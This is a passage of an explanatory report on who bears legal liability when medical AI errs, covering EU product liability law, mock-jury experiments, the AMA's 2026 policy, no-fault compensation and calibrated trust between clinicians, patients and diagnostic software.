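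Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that introduces a fast, accurate system for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. The clinic tells its physicians only to check the system's suggestions, and gives them so many more patients that most physicians simply accept the suggestions. If a patient is injured, the physician who approved the suggestion is the obvious person to sue, but the clinic created the conditions in which she approved it.

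A court could hold both of them liable. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from either one, who must then recover the other's share. Giorgetti and colleagues worry that physicians will bear more liability than their part in the decision justifies, becoming liability sinks for hospitals and manufacturers. Once Article 26 applies, a patient might usefully argue that the clinic failed to give staff the "necessary support" the article requires if they had no time to review an output.

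### Product liability

A developer can be liable even if it wasn't negligent. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. The rationale, according to Wei and colleagues, is that a company profiting from a product should also bear the costs of its defects.

Few Europeans have won compensation through product liability claims. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study that counted only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, or about 1.3 per country per year. Litigation becomes more expensive as products become more complex, so patients may prefer to sue the doctor or hospital even when the software was at fault.

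The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) should make these claims easier. It explicitly treats software as a product, except for free, open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Patients normally have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible.

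Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people may reasonably expect, given factors such as its instructions and foreseeable use. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is unsafe even though it doesn't burn anyone, and screening software that misses a cancer seems similar. Wei and colleagues argue that software that overlooks a tumour might escape the definition because it performed badly but wasn't unsafe in itself. This worry seems exaggerated for screening software, since its purpose is to prevent harm.

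But a single missed cancer doesn't prove that the software was defective, because nobody can reasonably expect it to find every tumour. The patient would have a stronger case by showing that the software missed more cancers than the developer had claimed, or that an update had made it worse. Under the directive, a developer remains liable for defects that arise from software updates under its control.

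It also limits two defences that might appeal to developers. A developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that a doctor also made a mistake, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. It also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. This limit on contracts could make a large difference. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death suit over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

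Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software already in use generally stays under the old rules. Patients can't sue a private company under the directive itself, so if a country misses the deadline, its patients may have to wait for these advantages.

### What mock jurors make of disagreement with AI

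American juries often decide whether a doctor met the standard of care, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer published an early experiment of this kind in 2021. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose, and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor in a similar way.

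In a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions the radiologist hadn't used AI, in some the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in others the AI had flagged it. The table gives the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

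| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged radiologists considerably more harshly for missing something the AI had flagged, but only slightly more leniently for missing something the AI had also missed. Participants who also learned how often the AI was wrong tended to be more lenient.

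Newer reports also suggest that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). This finding comes from simulated cases that everyday jurors evaluated (Das, *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials*).

Someone who reads a short description online may not decide as a jury would after days of testimony, and many real claims settle before trial. But the jurors' reaction to AI may be reasonable. A warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again, so jurors can fairly ask why she dismissed it. The answer depends on how many of the AI's warnings are false. If 19 out of 20 are, a careful radiologist will dismiss most warnings and may occasionally dismiss a correct one. The 19 healthy women never sue, so a jury sees only the woman whose cancer the radiologist missed.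 Telling jurors the false alarm rate is an easy way to correct for this.

### How liability can erase the savings

Wei and colleagues use a simple model to show why a doctor might follow advice that she doubts. Let p be the probability that an opaque AI system is right. If she rejects correct advice, she bears the full liability, L. If she follows wrong advice, she bears a smaller amount, S, because the developer may have to pay part of it. Otherwise she pays nothing. Her expected costs are:

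- Following the advice: (1 − p) × S
- Rejecting the advice: p × L

Following the advice costs her less whenever p is greater than S / (S + L). Suppose L is $100,000 and S is $40,000. If she only wants to minimize her expected liability, she should follow any advice with more than a 29% chance of being right. If she thinks the advice has a 40% chance of being right, her expected cost is $24,000 if she follows it and $40,000 if she rejects it. The law would thus encourage her to follow advice that she believes is probably wrong.

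In the model, any wrong decision leads to liability, which isn't true under negligence law. The model also treats all errors alike, but in breast screening a patient is much more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary recall. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore follow the AI when it flags an examination, but may well distrust it when it tags one as normal.

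This is a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or avoid risky patients mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In MASAI, radiologists recalled fewer than four in ten of the women with extra-high scores. If they had recalled all of these women for fear of a jury's verdict, total recalls in the AI group would have risen by roughly 300, or more than a quarter.

Fear of missing something can also make reviews longer. In the invented cost example, the whole saving would disappear if doctors spent eight minutes per case instead of four because they expected to be blamed for any error. Some of that extra time may prevent errors, but fear of liability gives doctors no reason to spend it where it would help patients most.

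Doctors can also avoid the problem by not using the AI. For *It's still 100% on me* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians wanted to use it to help patients and colleagues, but said that uncertainty about their legal liability would lead them to avoid its recommendations. A small set of interviews about a mock-up can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a hospital could pay for software and save nothing because its lawyers never explained to doctors what they would be liable for.

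Wei and colleagues think the remedy is AI that can explain its conclusions, because doctors could then assess its advice as they would a colleague's. Giorgetti and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that explanations of opaque systems are only approximations and can mislead. An explanation could even increase a doctor's liability, since a lawyer could ask why she hadn't noticed the flaw in it.

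### The American Medical Association's proposal

The AMA wants legislators to protect doctors. In 2023, it asked only that physicians' liability for using AI be limited and follow existing legal approaches, according to Medical Economics. The policy its House of Delegates adopted on 9 November 2026 goes further. The association will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, NewsBreak reports. The AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician when a defective product harms a patient.

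Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians who use a tool as intended, compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, and disclosure of each product's limitations and performance. The AMA says a hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for the resulting harmful errors. It gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to verify the data, so the argument for protecting her is strong.

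Protecting every doctor who rejects AI advice is harder to defend. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel considered most of the officers' responses to red alerts unjustified. If a doctor ignores a correct warning without reading it, and a child dies, the parents should be able to sue her, just as they could if she had ignored a warning from a nurse. Negligence law already protects a doctor who had good reasons for rejecting the advice, but she needs some assurance that a jury will recognise those reasons.

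Together, these protections could also leave patients with nobody to sue. Suppose software misses 2% of cancers, as its developer disclosed, and a doctor reasonably relies on it. The product isn't defective and the doctor isn't negligent, so a patient whose cancer they miss receives no compensation. This can happen under present law too, but protecting doctors even when they are careless would leave more patients in this position and give doctors less reason to be careful.

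Developers also have objections. They don't control whether a doctor gives the software the right data or has time to read its output, and compulsory insurance would raise their prices. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is already urging the FDA not to impose monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring. Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who says that different parties are responsible in different cases and "you can't just hold the end user responsible". This supports the AMA's complaint, but it counts equally against exempting doctors in advance.

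A narrower law would be better. It could presume that a doctor acted reasonably if she recorded a short medical reason for rejecting the AI's advice, unless the patient rebutted this with evidence of carelessness. It could also require the court to hear how often the AI's warnings are false. Doctors would still have a reason to think about each warning, but not to recheck everything or obey the software.

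### Insurance, indemnity and no-fault compensation

Indemnity clauses mainly determine which company bears a loss. If a developer promises to cover a hospital's losses from defects in its software, the patient can still sue the hospital, which then claims the money back from the developer. The promise is worth only as much as the developer can pay, so a hospital that buys from a start-up should also ask for proof of insurance. The AMA objects to clauses that protect the developer instead.

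Liability insurance ensures there is money to pay a successful claim. It can also improve safety if the insurer charges less for software with good audit results or refuses to cover a hospital that installs updates without testing them. Insurers need data on past errors to set such prices, but they have very little for new software. Liability insurance also pays only when someone is liable, so it doesn't help a woman if a careful doctor and a sound product both miss her cancer.

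A no-fault scheme could compensate the patient. New Zealand has one for injuries caused by medical treatment, which can include a failure to diagnose. The patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent, but generally can't sue for compensation if the scheme covers the injury. Sweden's patient insurance is narrower. It typically pays for injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided, so it would probably cover a missed tumour only if such a specialist would have seen it.

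The usual objection to no-fault schemes is that they weaken the incentive to prevent errors, because the people who make mistakes don't pay for them. A screening programme could reduce this problem if it paid the compensation itself. In the invented programme of 10,000 women, the AI cleared 5,000 examinations and missed one cancer that a radiologist would have found. Paying that woman €50,000 would cost €5 per woman screened. At the Swedish price of €2.70 per reading, the programme would save €13,500 by not having radiologists read the 5,000 examinations, plus the cost of about 25 unnecessary recalls. It would lose money by letting the AI clear these examinations alone unless those recalls would have cost at least about €1,460 each.

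A different price could reverse the result. At €12 per reading, the programme would save €60,000 and still have €10,000 left after compensating the woman. Having to compensate her would give the programme a financial reason to choose its cut-off carefully, which it wouldn't have if she bore the loss herself. The programme would also need a way to identify the women it owes. For example, specialists could reread the earlier mammograms of every woman who later develops cancer, without being told which ones the AI had cleared.

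## Trust between clinicians, patients and AI systems

Compensation helps a patient only after something has gone wrong. Before that, she has to decide whether to accept a result that software helped produce, and her doctor has to decide how far to rely on the software. The doctor needs to rely on it enough to preserve the savings, but not so much that errors get through.

### Trusting a person and relying on a device

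Philosophers often reserve the word "trust" for relationships with those who can owe us something, such as surgeons, and use "reliance" for dependence on things that cannot, such as lifts. A patient may feel betrayed by a surgeon who operates carelessly, but a lift that gets stuck has merely broken down.

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy in the full sense. He worries that having to rely on AI for medical decisions will weaken patients' trust in clinical relationships. A patient who used to trust her doctor's judgement would instead rely on a device that has no obligations to her.

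Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that at least one philosophical account of trust allows medical AI to be trustworthy. Some philosophers, for instance, think that trusting a system means only relying on it without doing much to monitor or control it. On this account, a radiologist who no longer rechecks the software's measurements trusts it, whether or not software can have obligations to her. *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of AI ethics in radiology and oncology, describes an intermediate position held by the philosopher Alvarado. He thinks AI can deserve at most the kind of trust we place in a source of information, and that it's an open question whether it deserves even that.

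The dispute is partly about how to use the word "trust", since both sides could agree that a program is right 99% of the time and can't apologise for its mistakes. Hatherley's distinction is still useful because it separates two questions a patient may have. She may want to know how often the software is right and who will answer to her if it's wrong, and better software improves only the answer to the first question.

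Using AI need not reduce trust. A patient doesn't have to trust the software if she can trust the hospital, the developer and the radiologist, who can all owe her duties. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) warns that even this kind of trust can leave people vulnerable, and favours reliance supported by strong laws and regulation. Such regulation also supports trust, since a hospital is easier to trust when someone else can hold it to its promises.

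### Why more trust isn't always better

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a set of recommendations from an international panel, advises promoting only well-founded trust in AI. People apply this standard to each case when their trust is calibrated, meaning that it varies with the software's reliability. Companies and governments, by contrast, often treat distrust of AI as a problem to overcome.

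Suppose software reads 1,000 X-rays. It misreads 1% of the 900 ordinary ones and 20% of the 100 from patients who have had chest surgery. A clinician working without it would misread 5% of each kind.

| What the clinician does | X-rays she reads herself | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every result | 0 | 29 |
| Ignores the software | 1,000 | 50 |
| Accepts a random half of the results | 500 | About 40 |
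| Reads only the X-rays of patients who have had surgery | 100 | 14 |

Calibrated trust produces the fewest errors and still saves 90% of the reading. Trusting the software moderately on every case does worse than accepting all of its results. The clinician can only calibrate her trust if someone has told her that the software performs poorly after surgery, so the duty to measure and disclose such weaknesses matters more than trying to make her feel confident.

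Questionnaires can easily miss the difference between the clinician who accepts everything and the one who reads only the surgical cases, because both might say that they trust the software a great deal. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of three decades of research, warns that some studies also confuse trust with satisfaction or with finding a system useful. Much of the review's evidence comes from short, low-risk laboratory experiments with non-specialists. Clinicians' statements about trust are therefore better evidence of what they want than of how well they use AI.

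### What clinicians say

The largest recent survey is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 American physicians answered in January and February. Reports of the survey differ on how many physicians use AI in their practices. A press release from the American Medical Association (2026) gives 81%, while TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) gives 72%.

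Of the 1,342 physicians counted in the survey report, 72% used at least one of 17 listed applications, 9% weren't sure which ones their practice offered, and 19% reported none. The 81% figure adds the unsure physicians to the users, so 72% is the right figure for use. A chart in the report correctly labels the 81% "any awareness or use". The share of users rose from 38% in 2023 to 72%, which is slightly less than double, not more than double as stated in the press release.

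Even the 72% figure is weak evidence about AI's role in clinical decisions. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and only 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis.

The association also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came first, with 31% of physicians ranking them as most important. Monitoring products after release came second. Rules about telling patients that AI was involved came last, just behind rules about patient consent.

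This supports the idea that physicians care who answers for errors, but the question asked about trust and adoption together. A physician who expects a clear framework to make developers liable has a good reason to rank it first, even if it wouldn't change her opinion of the software. Physicians ranked disclosure last, but they may still support it, because a ranking shows only relative importance.

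Other answers suggest that physicians want evidence more than endorsements. 88% considered it important that a trusted body validates a tool's safety and efficacy and monitors it over time. Fewer than half said the same about recommendations from leaders in their practice or specialty, or about other physicians using the tool. Most also wanted a say in adopting AI, with 55% wanting to be consulted and 30% wanting to be responsible.

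#### Responsibility for actions they didn't take

Interviews can show why clinicians give such answers, but not how common their reasons are. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI that plans and carries out several steps of work by itself. The researchers first explained this kind of AI to the participants, and most answers were about expectations rather than experience.

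The participants were fairly willing to delegate scheduling and paperwork, but more worried about delegating clinical tasks that involve risk or judgement. In both cases, they expected to remain responsible for what the AI did. One nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by the AI's mistake will come to the staff, even if the staff didn't make the decision. Another thought it would be hard to switch off after work if the system kept running and she might need to intervene.

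Participants said they would need to understand the AI's actions, be able to override them, and have clear limits on what it may do alone. These conditions are sensible but can conflict with saving time. Several participants expected checking to replace much of the work that AI removed. Clear limits help only if they specify what staff don't have to check.

Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, asked 11 Dutch cardiologists about a more conventional tool, ARGUS. It uses health records to identify patients with chest complaints who probably don't have coronary artery disease (narrowed heart arteries) and so may not need a scan. Ten of the cardiologists thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision, but some were uneasy about taking full responsibility for a system that is neither fully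 transparent nor perfectly accurate.

One cardiologist made an exception that fits the AMA's test well. The cardiologist said they would no longer be responsible if a hospital restricted their choices with strict rules about what to do above and below a certain score. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before most clinicians had used a language model, so opinions may have changed since.

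Opinion was more divided in Houston, where participants in three focus groups split over whether the clinician should take full responsibility for errors that result from AI (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*). The 19 participants, who met in 2025, were clinicians, developers, administrators, patient advocates and others. Opinion may have been more divided partly because the groups included non-clinicians, and partly because people who already work with AI volunteered.

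#### Fear of reporting a fault

The physicians whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed about a drug recommendation tool also saw themselves as responsible. The study's title, *It's still 100% on me*, quotes a physician explaining why consulting a patient's specialist, and recording the conversation, makes prescribing more comfortable. Almost all the physicians wanted to keep consulting colleagues, even when they agreed with the AI. If they did so for routine prescriptions, the consultations would take up their colleagues' time as well as their own, and the tool would not save time.

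Uncertainty about liability also made some physicians reluctant to report the tool's mistakes. One wondered whether ticking a feedback box would count as evidence in a lawsuit. Another didn't want to be liable for failing to catch the system's errors, and would have emailed the medical director instead of using the tool's feedback button.

This is a serious problem for any arrangement that relies on clinicians to notice faults. A hospital could reduce it by stating in writing that clinicians who report a fault aren't responsible for fixing it, and naming the person who is. A court might still use the report as evidence, so the hospital's lawyers would have to explain what protection the statement gives. The physicians were responding only to a mock-up, so it is unclear how often such fears stop people from reporting real faults.

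### What patients want, and how they react to disclosure

Drogt and colleagues also interviewed 20 patients, who agreed with each other less than the cardiologists did. Eleven thought the clinician should be fully responsible, one thought the developer should be, and another the software. Four wanted the clinician to be responsible for using and interpreting the tool, and the developer for the algorithm and its results.

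Eight patients said they would trust the tool if their doctor did, and three said the tool could help them trust their doctor's diagnosis. Either attitude is reasonable on its own, but together they could produce confidence based on little evidence. This could happen if the doctor trusts the tool because colleagues use it, and the patient trusts the doctor because the tool's output supports the diagnosis. Five of the 11 cardiologists said colleagues' use of the tool mattered to their trust. Fourteen patients and ten cardiologists also wanted evidence that the tool was valid, which is a much better basis for trust.

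Trust directly affects how much ARGUS saves. Half of the patients and seven of the 11 cardiologists worried that people with symptoms would want a scan for reassurance whatever the software's result. If ARGUS cleared 100 patients and 50 of them had a scan anyway, half of the expected saving on scans would be lost. Five patients insisted that cutting costs shouldn't compromise good care, and two said they would trust the tool less if health insurers were involved. A hospital might therefore earn more trust by explaining how it will use the time or money it saves, for instance to shorten the wait for patients who need a scan.

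The patients had all taken part in the research project developing ARGUS, so they were probably more favourable to it than most people. They were also describing how they expected to react.

Experiments that vary what people believe about the source of medical advice give more direct evidence. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports a series of experiments in which people were less willing to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human one. Their reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision. This suggests that patients accept AI more readily if they know a clinician decides.

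Human involvement reassured people less in a later study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024). Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people the same medical advice, presented as coming from a physician, from AI, or from both. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought AI had played any part, even alongside a physician.

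The two studies used different scenarios, so they don't show exactly when a human's involvement reassures people. The participants also weren't making decisions about their own illnesses. Still, the change in trust that Reis and colleagues found can't reflect the quality of the advice, because that quality never changed. A hospital that tells patients about its AI may lose some of their trust for reasons unrelated to how good the AI is.

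Clinicians could be tempted not to tell patients when they use AI. One physician in Mansi and colleagues' study preferred not to mention the tool because they feared seeming no better than the computer. In Houston, clinicians and patient advocates disagreed about whether to notify patients, although only two patient advocates took part. Ulizio and colleagues report that Texas now requires healthcare workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis. Even without such a law, secrecy is a poor way to keep trust, because patients who find out later may reasonably wonder what else they weren't told.

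### How a clear division could build trust or undermine it

A clear division of responsibility could give people better reasons to trust each other. A radiologist has less reason to recheck everything if she knows which warning signs she must check and that nobody will blame her for what she couldn't have seen. If she can also stop the software for a particular patient, she doesn't have to choose between trusting it completely and not using it. A nurse who knows who handles faults can report a strange result without wondering whether she will be held responsible for it.

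Patients would benefit from knowing whom to ask about their results. A screening programme could write to tell a woman that software classified her mammogram as normal, that no radiologist looked at it, and that she can ask a named doctor for a human reading. This might alarm some women, but it would let them decide how much to rely on the result. Many requests for a human reading would also give the programme an early sign that women don't accept the arrangement.

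The same letter could mislead women if the named doctor had no real power. Suppose she can't see which version of the software scored an examination, has no time for extra readings, and can't change the cut-off. Her name might reassure the women, but it wouldn't make them safer. She could only apologise after a missed cancer, and she would probably become a liability sink.

A vague description of human review can have the same effect. "A radiologist reviewed your images" could describe a 16-second confirmation or a full independent reading, but most patients would probably imagine the full reading. The hospital should tell patients what the radiologist did, and anyone it names as responsible should be able to investigate a complaint, arrange another reading and have the software suspended.

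Clear roles could also make staff less watchful. If the hospital tests every update, a radiologist may assume any odd result has a harmless explanation. One of the nurses in Germany worried that people stop questioning a system because it usually works, and staff might stop questioning a division of responsibility for the same reason. Staff therefore need to hear about the faults others find, as well as the procedures meant to prevent them.

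A clear division of responsibility might increase trust within a clinical team, but this remains a hypothesis. The surveys and interviews recorded what people wanted or expected, and the experiments with patients varied only the supposed source of advice or care. Liu and Wu varied what physicians read about responsibility, but the physicians worked with a chatbot, not with colleagues whose duties had changed.

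A hospital group could test the idea by introducing a written division of responsibility in randomly chosen departments. It should measure how often clinicians accept correct and incorrect AI outputs, how quickly staff report faults, whether patients know whom to ask, and how much everyone says they trust the arrangement. If trust ratings rose but clinicians accepted more of the AI's errors, the new division would have made patients less safe.
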